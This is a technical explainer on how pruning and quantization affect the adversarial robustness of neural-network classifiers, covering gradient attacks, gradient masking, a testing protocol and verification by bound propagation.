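# Verifying and measuring the robustness of compressed neural networks

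## Compressed networks and what it means for one to be robust

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, its weights. It computes in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and one more constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In a classifier, the last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

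Compression makes a neural network smaller or reduces the computation it needs. Developers remove some of the weights, or store and compute with them in fewer bits, and either step changes the network's function a little. A network is robust if it still answers correctly when its input changes slightly. Many networks that classify ordinary photographs well misclassify them after alterations too small for a person to see. Anyone who puts a compressed network into a car or a medical device therefore has reason to check its robustness. The two main ways to do so are attacks, which search for a slightly altered input that the network gets wrong, and formal verification, which tries to prove that no such input exists.

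### Why developers compress networks

The most obvious reason to compress a network is to save memory. A weight in the standard 32-bit format takes four bytes, so a language model with 7 billion weights takes 28 GB. *Large Models for Small Devices* (Das, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the same model at 7 GB with 8-bit integers and 3.5 GB with 4-bit ones. Edge devices, meaning phones, cameras and other machines that run a network locally instead of in a data centre, often have less than 8 GB of memory, according to the survey *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026). Such a device cannot hold the 32-bit version and can barely hold the 8-bit one. Integer arithmetic also tends to be faster and use less energy on embedded chips.

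Das and colleagues cover hardware ranging from phones and Nvidia's Jetson boards down to the Raspberry Pi and microcontrollers. Data centres use compressed networks too. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a phone model with 2 bits per weight and a server model with an average of 3.56 bits per weight.

### Pruning, quantization and binarization

Pruning removes weights from a network, and the pruning ratio is the fraction removed. The usual method removes the weights with the smallest magnitudes, on the reasoning that a weight near zero adds little to any sum. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, define a mask M with M_ij = 1 if |W_ij| > t and 0 otherwise, where t is a threshold the developer chooses. The pruned network uses M_ij · W_ij in place of W_ij. For example, pruning the weights 0.83, −0.60, 0.07 and −0.12 at a ratio of 50% leaves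 0.83, −0.60, 0 and 0. Any threshold between 0.12 and 0.60 gives this result. The developer can set one threshold for the whole network or a separate one for each layer, and can then retrain the remaining weights (fine-tuning) to recover lost accuracy.

Removing single weights leaves scattered zeros in matrices of the same shape, so it saves time only if the software can skip the zeros. Structured pruning shrinks the matrices by removing whole neurons, or whole channels in an image network, but this doesn't guarantee a faster device. When Das and colleagues pruned 1% of the channels in part of a small language model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, it lost 16 points out of 100 on a reading-comprehension test. In their experiments, pruning also made some stored models 21–49% larger, because the file format packs weights into fixed-size blocks and the pruned layers no longer fitted them. On image segmentation,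 where a network labels every pixel, pruning cut model size by nearly 80% with almost no loss of quality.

Quantization keeps all the weights and makes each one coarser. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, give the standard formula:

V_int = clamp(round(V/s) + z, lower, upper)

Here V is the real value and s is the scale factor, the size of one step. The zero-point z is a whole number that shifts the range when the values do not centre on zero. Clamping replaces values below the lower limit with that limit, and values above the upper limit with the upper limit. The network computes s · (V_int − z) to recover an approximate real value.

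Signed 4-bit integers run from −8 to 7. Let s = 0.25 and z = 0. The weight 0.83 becomes 0.83/0.25 = 3.32, which rounds to 3. The integer 3 represents 0.75, so the error is 0.08. The weight 2.40 becomes 9.6, which rounds to 10 and is clamped to 7. The integer 7 represents 1.75, so the error is 0.65. Rounding alone causes an error of at most half a step (0.125 here), but clamping has no such limit. A larger s avoids clamping but allows larger rounding errors, so the choice of s is a compromise.

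Activations, the values that pass between layers, are usually treated the same way. In the networks that Debbas and colleagues analyse, each hidden layer rounds its sums and clamps them to a range that starts at 0, so negative sums become 0, as they would with ReLU. Because of the rounding, a small change in the input either leaves a neuron's output unchanged or moves it by at least one full step.

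Post-training quantization applies the formula to a finished network. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would prevent the weights from updating, so training usually treats the slope as 1 inside the clamping range and 0 outside it. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*, released in June 2026, use this method to shrink the smallest Gemma 4 model to about 1 GB, with some parts at 2 bits. Google reports better quality than with post-training quantization. Apple also used quantization-aware training for its 2026 models, including models that run on servers.

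The extreme case is the binarized network, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes its building block in three steps: a weighted sum, a rescaling of that sum, and a sign function that outputs +1 if the result is at least zero and −1 otherwise. The biases and rescaling constants remain real numbers. Distillation, the other common compression method, trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. The result is an ordinary network, so the usual methods of attack and proof apply to it.

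### Local robustness

Let x be an input consisting of d numbers, for instance the pixel values of a picture, let y be its correct class, and let f_i(x) be the network's score for class i. The margin is

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_i(x), with the maximum over all classes i other than y.

A positive margin means a correct answer. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to each input value. A network is locally robust at x if the predicted class stays the same for every x′ with

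|x′_j − x_j| ≤ ε for all j = 1, …, d.

For an input that the network classifies correctly, this means that the smallest value of m(x′) over all those x′ is above zero. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states the verification problem in this form. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite sign convention, so in its formulas the desired value is negative.

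The allowed inputs form a box around x. Xu and Singh use radii common in this literature: 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At 8/255, each colour value may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, list other distances, such as the number of values changed, the sum of the changes, or the Euclidean distance. For binarized inputs, Zhang and colleagues count how many entries flip (the Hamming distance). Meng and colleagues also point out that robustness means little if the radius is tiny, and that if the radius is large enough, the altered picture may show something else, in which case the network should change its answer.

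A classifier with two inputs and two classes, A and B, is small enough to check by hand. Suppose its margin, the score of A minus the score of B, is 0.83·x₁ − 0.60·x₂. At the input (1, 0.5) the margin is 0.53, so the classifier chooses A. The most damaging change within radius ε lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, which reduces the margin by 1.43ε. The classifier is therefore robust at this point for any ε below 0.53/1.43, about 0.37. Quantizing with scale factor s = 0.25 turns the weights into 0.75 and −0.50. The margin falls to 0.50, but the worst change now reduces it by only 1.25ε, so the safe radius rises to 0.40. At (0.5, 1), which both versions put in class B, the safe radius falls from about 0.13 to 0.10. Even in this small example, compression makes the classifier more robust at one point and less robust at another.

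The shortcut works because the score is linear. ReLU neurons break the function into many linear pieces, and the worst point of the box may lie in any of them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard result that deciding local robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids running times that grow exponentially in the worst case.

The definition is local, so robustness at one picture implies nothing about robustness at another. It also requires only that the prediction be stable, not that it be correct. As Brau and colleagues note, a network that is confidently wrong at x can be provably robust there, and the proof then guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

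### What an attack can settle and what a proof can settle

A successful attack is conclusive. The altered input is there, and anyone can run the network on it and see the wrong answer. A failed attack leaves the matter open, because a better search might have succeeded. In the example above, take ε = 0.39 around the point (1, 0.5). The original classifier is not robust at that radius, but the inputs that it gets wrong fill one small corner of the box, about 0.13% of its area. Someone who tried random points would hit that corner about once in 790 draws. (Real attacks follow the slope of the scores and do much better than this.)

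A proof of robustness covers every input in the box, including those nobody tried. But if a verifier fails to find a proof, the network may not be robust, or the verifier's estimates may be too coarse.

Over a test set, this gives two numbers. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved locally robust. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network classifies correctly even after a given attack. Every input with a valid proof is robust, and every robust input that the network gets right survives every attack within the radius, so

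certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The gap between the certified lower bound and the upper bound can be large. Maleki and colleagues describe an MNIST network with an upper bound of 48%. A fast verifier certified 14% of the inputs. A slower one with tighter estimates certified 22%, and would have certified more if it had converged on every input. Running the fast verifier first and the slow one on the remaining inputs certified 36%, so the true figure lies between 36% and 48%. Because certified accuracy can vary this much for the same network, a compressed network with a higher certified accuracy than its original may be more robust, or may only be easier to verify.

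The lower bound holds only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never declares a non-robust input robust. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves that the input is robust or finds an altered version that changes the network's prediction. Checking every possible image is sound and complete but infeasible. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and if each can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are 3^784 images to check, or about 10^374. Meng and colleagues describe a trade-off between soundness, completeness and finishing in reasonable time. Early verifiers mostly sacrificed speed, while newer ones mostly sacrifice completeness.

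Many robustness proofs may not be sound for the program that runs the network, because they assume exact real arithmetic while the program rounds at every step. Only a few of the 39 works in the survey by Meng and colleagues account for this rounding.

### The measures in use

Results in this field come in five forms.

- Yes or no at a fixed radius: is the network locally robust at this input for this ε?
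- The largest safe radius: how large can ε become before some altered input changes the answer?
- The share (or number) of violating inputs: how much of the box does the network get wrong?
- The probability of agreement with the original: for what share of inputs do the outputs of the compressed network and its original stay within a set tolerance?
- Accuracy over a test set: for what share of test inputs is the network both correct and robust, as bounded by certified accuracy and accuracy under attack?

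A complete verifier that returns yes or no can also find the largest safe radius by bisection. The user tests the radius in the middle of the range, keeps the half that must contain the limit, and repeats. Ten calls narrow the range by a factor of about a thousand.

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) argued for counting violations instead of asking whether there are any. Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that some violating input almost surely exists in practice, which would make it rather uninformative to report only that a network is not robust. They count violations exactly for binarized networks, which is possible because such a network has only finitely many inputs. Whether a small share of violations is acceptable depends on where the alterations come from. A violating share of 0.13% of the box may be an acceptable risk if the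 alterations are random sensor noise, but it is not much better than 13% if someone is looking for that corner.

### Being robust and behaving like the original

Discussions of compressed networks often confuse whether the compressed network is robust with whether it behaves like the original. The first question involves one network and many inputs near x, while the second involves two networks given the same input. Debbas and colleagues call this difference fundamental.

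Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, define strict similarity for a network f and its compressed version f′. With τ for the tolerance, the condition is

|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ τ for every input x in a given region.

A quantization error bound proves this kind of statement for a quantized network. Li and colleagues consider the strict version too harsh for many uses, since one rare exception is enough to fail it. A compressed network that disagrees with the original on 0.5% of inputs fails just as one that disagrees on 10% does. Their alternative requires the two networks to agree on at least a fraction γ of the inputs.

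Ordinary test accuracy is a poor way to answer either question. Das and colleagues report a compressed and partly retrained language model that scored 71% on a set of yes-or-no questions even though it gave the same answer to 97% of them. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the "yes" and the "no" questions, was 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Over all inputs between 0 and 1, the original and quantized versions of the small classifier never differ by more than 0.10 in score, so they pass a similarity test with τ = 0.10. They still give different answers on 2.8% of those inputs, because a small change in score can change the answer where the margin is thin. At (0.7, 1), for example, the original's score difference is −0.019 (class B) and the quantized version's is +0.025 (class A). Matching the original closely also doesn't make a compressed network robust,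 since a perfect copy of a fragile network is just as fragile.

When the original network's margin is wide enough, a limit on how much quantization lowers it can prove that the quantized network is robust. Within ε = 0.2 of the point (1, 0.5), the original's margin never drops below 0.244, and quantization never lowers it by more than 0.066. The quantized network's margin therefore stays above 0.17, which proves it robust there without a separate analysis. Its true minimum is 0.25, so this bound is fairly loose. At ε = 0.39, the quantized network is robust, but this argument cannot show it because the original is not robust at that radius.

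## Measuring robustness by attack

Random noise is a poor test of robustness. In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) added random changes of up to 8/255 to the colour values of CIFAR-10 photographs, and a network's accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 91%. When they used the gradient of that network's loss to choose changes within the same limit, its accuracy fell to 1%. Accuracy under attack therefore means little unless the attack is specified. This matters even more for quantized networks, because the standard attack can fail on them for reasons unrelated to robustness.

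### Projected gradient descent

The slope-following attack in that experiment was projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common attack in this literature. It needs a loss, a single number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The usual loss is ℓ = −log p_y, where y is the correct class and p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_k exp(f_k) converts the network's scores into probabilities. The attack runs as follows.

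1. Pick a random starting point x⁰ in the box around the input x.
2. Compute the gradient, meaning how fast the loss rises or falls with each input value.
3. Move every input value by a fixed step η in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a value has moved more than ε from its original, pull it back to the edge of the box.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps are done, and check whether the network's answer is wrong.

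Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, write the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = P(xᵗ + η · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(xᵗ, y))),

where P is the projection in step 4. They use ε = 8/255, η = 2/255 and T = 20. Evaluators often repeat the run from several random starting points (restarts) and count the picture as misclassified if any run succeeds. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version, with η = ε. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start.

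On the two-input classifier from the previous section, with margin 0.83·x₁ − 0.60·x₂, the attack starts at (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.39 and η = 0.13. Each step lowers x₁ by 0.13 and raises x₂ by 0.13, so the margin falls from 0.53 to 0.34, 0.16 and then −0.03. The attack takes three steps to reach the corner where the margin is negative, which random guessing hits about once in 790 draws.

### What AutoAttack adds

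Running PGD requires choosing the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a bad choice makes the network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, published in 2020, removes these choices by running four attacks with fixed settings. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) summarises its parts.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, halving it when fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss. One version uses the loss above. The other divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change this loss. The third attack, FAB, looks for the nearest point with a different answer by repeatedly treating the boundary between classes as flat. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It adds random square patches to the picture and keeps those that increase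 the error. A picture counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks makes the network misclassify it.

### Why quantization misleads gradient attacks

Suppose the small classifier rounds each input to the nearest multiple of 0.25, much as a quantized network rounds its activations. Its margin at (1, 0.5) is still 0.53, but the corner (0.61, 0.89) now rounds to (0.5, 1), where the margin is −0.185. The rounded classifier gets about 0.65% of the box wrong, five times as much as before. But PGD fails. Moving x₁ from 1 to 0.99 does not change the output, so the slope is zero and the attack stays where it started.

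In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) compare the rounded function to a staircase, which also has no defined slope at the jumps. Costa and Pinto measured the effect on a small CIFAR-10 network by comparing its outputs at neighbouring inputs. About 70% of the estimated slopes were zero in the 32-bit version, 73% in the 16-bit and 88% in the 8-bit. This problem is usually called gradient masking.

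Gupta and Ajanthan found another cause in binarized networks, whose scores can lie very far apart. The gradient of the loss is

∂ℓ/∂x = Σ_i (p_i − [i = y]) · ∂f_i/∂x,

where [i = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. When the network is extremely confident, p_y is almost 1, the other probabilities are almost 0, and every factor in front of the slopes nearly vanishes. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17.

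To fix this, they multiply all the scores by a constant β before computing the loss. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so the network's predictions stay the same. With β = 0.1, a margin of 40 becomes 4, and in a two-class network 1 − p_y rises from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.018.

A VGG-16 network with binarized weights and activations had 89.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 78.0% under ordinary PGD at 8/255. Twenty restarts lowered the accuracy under attack to 59.3%. PGD on the rescaled scores lowered it to 0.02% or less, about the same as for the full-precision network, so nearly all the apparent robustness came from the failure of ordinary PGD.

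The constant β has to suit the network. Gupta and Ajanthan compute it either from how much the network amplifies small input changes or from the curvature of the loss. Setting β = 0.1 instead weakened the attack on a binarized network that had been trained on attacked images, and accuracy under attack rose from 41.3% to 54.2%.

AutoAttack's scale-free loss only partly solves the problem of overconfident scores. On a binarized ResNet-18, accuracy was 6.3% under self-adjusting PGD with that loss and 21.5% under Square Attack, but only 0.03% under PGD on rescaled scores.

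### Attacks that work despite the rounding

The simplest repair is to replace the slope of the rounding step with a useful one. Lin and colleagues write the rounding as

y = x + stop_gradient(Quantize(x) − x).

The value of y is still Quantize(x), but the software treats the bracket as a constant when it computes slopes, so the slope of y is 1. This is the straight-through gradient, which quantization-aware training also uses. In the rounded example, it restores the slopes 0.83 and −0.60, and the same three steps of 0.13 reach the corner where the classifier fails. But it is the gradient of a smoother function than the one that runs, so it can point in a bad direction.

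Gradient-free attacks use only the network's outputs, but rounding can still make them fail. The ZOO attack estimates each slope by moving one input value up and down by a small amount h. In the rounded example with h = 0.01, the estimate at x₁ = 1 is zero. At x₁ = 0.875, where the rounded value jumps, it is 10.4, more than twelve times the slope of the unrounded classifier. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) reports this problem in a CIFAR-10 network with 2-bit weights and activations. The network kept 83% accuracy under ZOO but fell to 0% under SPSA, a gradient-free attack that changes all the input values at once.

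A third approach is to attack the full-precision network, whose gradients are informative, and then run the altered images through the quantized one. Costa and Pinto compared this with attacking the quantized network directly, using an 8-bit ResNet-8 of a kind that runs on microcontrollers. Square Attack left the quantized network with 82.3% accuracy when they ran it directly on that network, but 29.9% when they ran it on the full-precision network and transferred the images.

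An attack transfers poorly from the original network to the compressed one if it stops as soon as it crosses the original's decision boundary. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, reduced the original's accuracy to 6.6% but the 8-bit version's only to 78.4%. Rounding can cancel a change that barely succeeded, so a transferred attack should use the whole allowed radius.

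An attacker who doesn't have the original can train a substitute. Huckelberry and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only the predicted class. They sent 50,000 pictures to the target and trained an ordinary network on its answers until the two agreed on 82–84% of pictures. Attacking this substitute with PGD at 8/255 produced pictures that cut the accuracy of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network from 85.3% to 38.0%. They estimated that the queries would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the microcontroller.

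An attack that is stronger on the substitute is not always stronger on the target. On a two-class task (person or no person), PGD left the target with 75.7% accuracy, while the one-step FGSM left it with 73.4%.

Sources disagree about how well attacks transfer to quantized networks. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes transferred attacks as often more successful on quantized networks than on full-precision ones. Bernhard and colleagues, as well as Costa and Pinto, measured lower success on quantized networks, and Huckelberry and colleagues found almost no difference. Testing with transferred attacks is necessary, but their failure is very weak evidence that a network is robust.

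### What experiments find for quantized networks

The table compares full-precision networks with their quantized versions under the same attack. All results are for CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 0.03 (8/255), and the last two columns give accuracy under attack in percent. "Adversarial" training means the network was trained on attacked images.

| Source | Quantized network | Training | Attack | Full precision | Quantized |
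|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Wide ResNet, 4-bit activations | ordinary | FGSM | 39.3 | 19.0 |
| Bernhard and colleagues | convolutional network, 4 bits | ordinary | SPSA | 0 | 0 |
| Bernhard and colleagues | convolutional network, 1 bit | ordinary | SPSA | 0 | 16 |
| Gupta and Ajanthan | ResNet-18, 1-bit weights | ordinary | PGD, rescaled scores | 0 | 0 |
| Huckelberry and colleagues | small ResNet, 8 bits | ordinary | PGD, transferred | 40.2 | 38.0 |
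| Lin and colleagues | ResNet-18, 2-bit activations | adversarial | PGD | 50.5 | 48.9 |
| Gupta and Ajanthan | ResNet-18, 1-bit weights | adversarial | PGD, rescaled scores | 47.2 | 39.3–42.1 |

Networks have hardly any robustness to lose after ordinary training, and a strong attack brings the accuracy of both the original and quantized versions close to zero. The exception is the 1-bit network of Bernhard and colleagues, which kept 16% accuracy. A better attack would probably reduce this too, since rescaling made attacks on other binarized networks more effective. After adversarial training, quantization lowered accuracy under attack by about 2 to 8 points. None of these results shows that quantization makes a network substantially more robust.

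Huckelberry and colleagues argue that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. Their figures don't really support this, since the same attack hurt the full-precision network almost as much, and a two-point gap on 1,000 test pictures could easily be chance. They also report beating earlier direct attacks by more than 20 points, but those attacks used different radii and sometimes a different distance measure. The experiment does show that a deployed 8-bit network can be about as fragile as its original even where direct attacks make it look safe.

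Lin and colleagues investigated why quantization hurt robustness, since rounding should remove small changes. They compared a network's activations on clean and attacked pictures. With 3-bit rounding, changes of up to about 3/255 shrank and larger ones grew, because a value pushed over a rounding threshold moves by a whole step. Each layer also tends to enlarge the change it receives, so even a small change to the picture can become large in later layers.

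Defensive Quantization adds a training penalty that keeps WᵀW close to the identity matrix for each weight matrix W, so that layers stretch distances as little as possible. Under FGSM at 8/255, quantized networks trained with this penalty scored 49.8–51.8%, slightly above the 49.1% of a full-precision network with the same penalty. Under PGD, the 1-bit version fell to 4%. Adding adversarial training raised this to 50%, compared with 44% for adversarial training alone. The penalty seems to help, but most of the protection came from adversarial training.

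*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) also tested adversarial patches, which change one region of a picture strongly instead of changing every pixel a little. Patches made on a 32-bit network stayed effective against 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit versions. Low-bit networks resisted weak pixel-level attacks better, but their accuracy fell more steeply as the radius grew.

### What experiments find for pruned networks

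Pruning adds no rounding, so a pruned network's gradients are as usable for attacks as those of the original network. Weak attacks still overstate a pruned network's accuracy under attack, but by a few percentage points rather than dozens.

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, pruned an adversarially trained VGG-16 and attacked it with 10-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Without retraining, accuracy under attack fell by 5% of its original value at a pruning ratio of 49%, and clean accuracy fell by the same share at 59%. The type of retraining affected accuracy under attack far more than the removal of weights did. Retraining on clean images preserved clean accuracy but drove accuracy under attack towards zero as the pruning ratio rose. With adversarial retraining, networks pruned to a tenth of their size kept on average 92.5% of their accuracy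 under attack.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, combined pruning and adversarial training in one process. It alternates between training the weights on attacked images and pulling them towards the nearest set of weights that meets the pruning target. Starting from a ResNet-18 with 49.3% accuracy under 10-step PGD at 8/255, they got 48.0% with half the filters, 42.9% with an eighth and 38.0% with a sixteenth. Training networks of the same size from scratch gave 42.5% with an eighth of the filters and 34.4% with a sixteenth, so pruning had almost no advantage at an eighth. The advantage was much larger on MNIST, where the smallest network got stuck at 11.35% when trained from scratch but scored 92.2% under attack when pruned from a network eight times as wide.

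These studies relied on PGD. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 26 methods for making pruned networks robust and found that only nine of the papers used AutoAttack, though a few came out before it existed. Three of the 26 used PGD with fewer than ten steps. Piras and colleagues then ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on the full test set against 168 networks, covering every method for which they could get working code. The table gives the percent accuracy under AutoAttack of some of their ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, pruned by removing single weights.

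| Method | 90% pruned | 95% pruned | 99% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP (learns how much to prune in each layer) | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
| FlyingBird (removes and regrows weights during training) | 46.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 |
| PwoA (trains the pruned network to imitate the original) | 45.4 | 41.3 | 29.0 |
| Smallest weights, same ratio in every layer | 39.7 | 37.6 | 30.0 |
| Smallest weights, ratio computed for each layer | 42.2 | 39.9 | 37.0 |

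The network that HARP and PwoA started from scored 49.5% before pruning, so HARP lost only about four points after removing 99% of the weights. Much of the difference between methods comes from how they spread the pruning over the layers. With a rule for setting each layer's ratio that takes little compute, simply removing the smallest weights worked better than some far more elaborate methods.

Published PGD figures were higher than the AutoAttack results in every case, by 1.7 to 6.4 points. The change of attack explains only part of this difference, because Piras and colleagues trained and pruned the networks again, and in two cases their networks fell about 5 and 15 points short of the published results.

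They also measured accuracy over a range of radii, and the ranking changed with the radius. HARP was best at small radii, FlyingBird in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA, a method that learns which weights to remove, at larger ones. A ranking at 8/255 alone would have put FlyingBird first.

The newest result, from *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), is more favourable to pruning. Networks with 80% of their weights removed outperformed the unpruned ones at nearly every attack strength on PACS and OfficeHome, two collections of pictures in several visual styles. The method removes the weights that react most to a change of style, and the paper suggests that attacks exploit the same weights. The tests used FGSM and PGD attacks. The gain may be real, but it needs to be tested with AutoAttack before anyone relies on it.

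### Why the studies disagree

Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed this literature in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* and found contradictory results. Differences in how the studies trained and tested their networks explain much of the contradiction.

Attack strength explains the most extreme claims. The fully binarized network of Bernhard and colleagues kept 66% accuracy under BIM and 16% under SPSA at the same radius. A study that stopped at BIM would have reported a remarkable defence. (The Carlini–Wagner attack brought it down to 11%, but that attack has no fixed radius, and its largest changes averaged 0.08 instead of 0.03.)

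Similar caution applies to Costa and Pinto's conclusion that lower precision moves inputs further from the boundary between classes, which they infer from the larger changes that attacks needed on 8-bit networks. An attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, and that limit is loose when the attack works poorly.

The measured effect of pruning also depends on how the network is retrained and what it is compared with. Ordinary retraining after pruning destroys robustness that adversarial retraining would have kept. A pruned network can be less robust than the large original but more robust than an equally small network trained from scratch, so the same experiment can be used to argue that pruning harms robustness or that it helps.

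The effect of bit width depends on which values are quantized and on the attack radius. Bernhard and colleagues found that quantizing only the weights to between 1 and 4 bits made almost no difference, but quantizing the activations as well caused the gradient masking. The radius matters because coarse rounding erases small changes and magnifies large ones. Costa and Pinto's 8-bit network looked robust to Square Attack with changes of about 0.01, which is under 3/255, while Lin and colleagues found quantization harmful at 8/255.

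*Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (2019) cites an earlier finding that moderate pruning improved robustness but that leaving fewer than 5% of the weights could damage it. HARP's results with 99% of the weights pruned show that this threshold does not always hold.

### A protocol for testing a compressed network

An evaluation that avoids these problems could go as follows.

1. **Count successes on the deployed network.** The search for altered pictures can use any copy, but the final accuracy should come from the integer program that will actually run. Store the pictures in the format the device receives, and check afterwards that they are still within ε.
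2. **Adapt the gradient attack to the arithmetic.** Build a copy with the device's scale factors, rounding and clamping, and give the rounding steps straight-through gradients. Costa and Pinto explain that the microcontroller software they studied varies the number format even within a layer, which is why ordinary gradient attacks cannot run on it directly. If the scores are far apart, rescale them for that network.
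3. **Increase the effort until the result stops falling.** Run PGD with more steps and more restarts until accuracy under attack levels off. Piras and colleagues regard ten steps as a bare minimum that often gives poor results.
4. **Use several kinds of attack.** Add AutoAttack on the adapted copy, a gradient-free attack on the deployed network, and PGD transferred from the full-precision network at the full radius. A picture counts as correctly classified only if it survives all of them.
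5. **Look for signs of gradient masking.** It is suspicious if a transferred attack beats a direct one, or if one step works better than twenty. Test a huge radius as well. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so accuracy above 10% on ten equally common classes means that the attack is failing.
6. **Attack the original in the same way and report everything.** This includes the training method, pruning ratio, bit widths of weights and activations, clean accuracy, radius, step size, steps, restarts and number of test pictures. With 1,000 pictures, a result near 40% has a margin of error of about three points either way.

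## How a verifier computes a guarantee

A verifier proves local robustness by computing a positive lower bound on the margin over the whole box of allowed inputs. The bound doesn't have to be exact, so if the smallest margin in the box is 0.5, a lower bound of 0.1 still proves robustness.

Most verifiers get their lower bound by bound propagation, which means computing, layer by layer, ranges that contain every value a neuron can take. A very small network is enough to show the main methods. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons, and the margin

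m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

At most one of the two ReLU terms is positive, and their sum is the absolute value of x. The smallest margin is therefore 0.5, at x = 1 and x = −1, so the network is robust. A verifier has to prove this with a procedure that also works on networks with thousands of neurons and no such shortcut.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest procedure passes a range through the network instead of a single value. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

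μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new range runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. Since ReLU never decreases, applying it to both ends gives the range after the ReLU.

In the example, the input has centre 0 and radius 1. The two neurons receive x and −x, so both inputs range from −1 to 1, and ReLU turns this range into 0 to 1. The last layer subtracts both outputs from 1.5. The margin then has centre 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which gives bounds of −0.5 and 1.5. Because the lower bound is negative, it does not prove that the margin stays positive.

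The bound is loose because the calculation treats the neurons as independent. The margin could be −0.5 only if both neurons output 1 at once, but one outputs 1 only at x = 1 and the other only at x = −1. Such errors accumulate in larger networks because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

An easy improvement is to bound the differences between class scores directly, which Gowal and colleagues do by merging the subtraction into the last layer. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1, and that two classes have scores 2 + x and x. Bounding the scores separately gives ranges of 1 to 3 and −1 to 1, which only show that the difference is at least 0, although it is always 2. With ten classes, the verifier has to bound nine differences.

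Interval bound propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. It is sound but incomplete, and giving it more time does not improve its result.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. It encloses every ReLU between straight lines, which makes it possible to bound the whole network by a linear function. Suppose that a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z, and if u ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable and a single line describes it exactly. If l < 0 < u, it is an unstable neuron, and

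αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN that applies these lines from the output backwards. To bound the margin from below, CROWN uses the upper line for a neuron with a negative weight and the lower line for one with a positive weight. It then expresses z through the previous layer and repeats this until only the input is left. The result is a linear function a·x + c that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over a box with centre x₀ and radius ε is

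a·x₀ + c − ε · Σ|a_j|.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons. Both have negative weights, so CROWN uses the upper lines (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2:

m(x) ≥ 1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (−x + 1)/2 = 0.5.

The terms in x cancel, which is how the method accounts for the fact that the two neurons cannot both be large. The bound of 0.5 proves robustness and happens to equal the true minimum.

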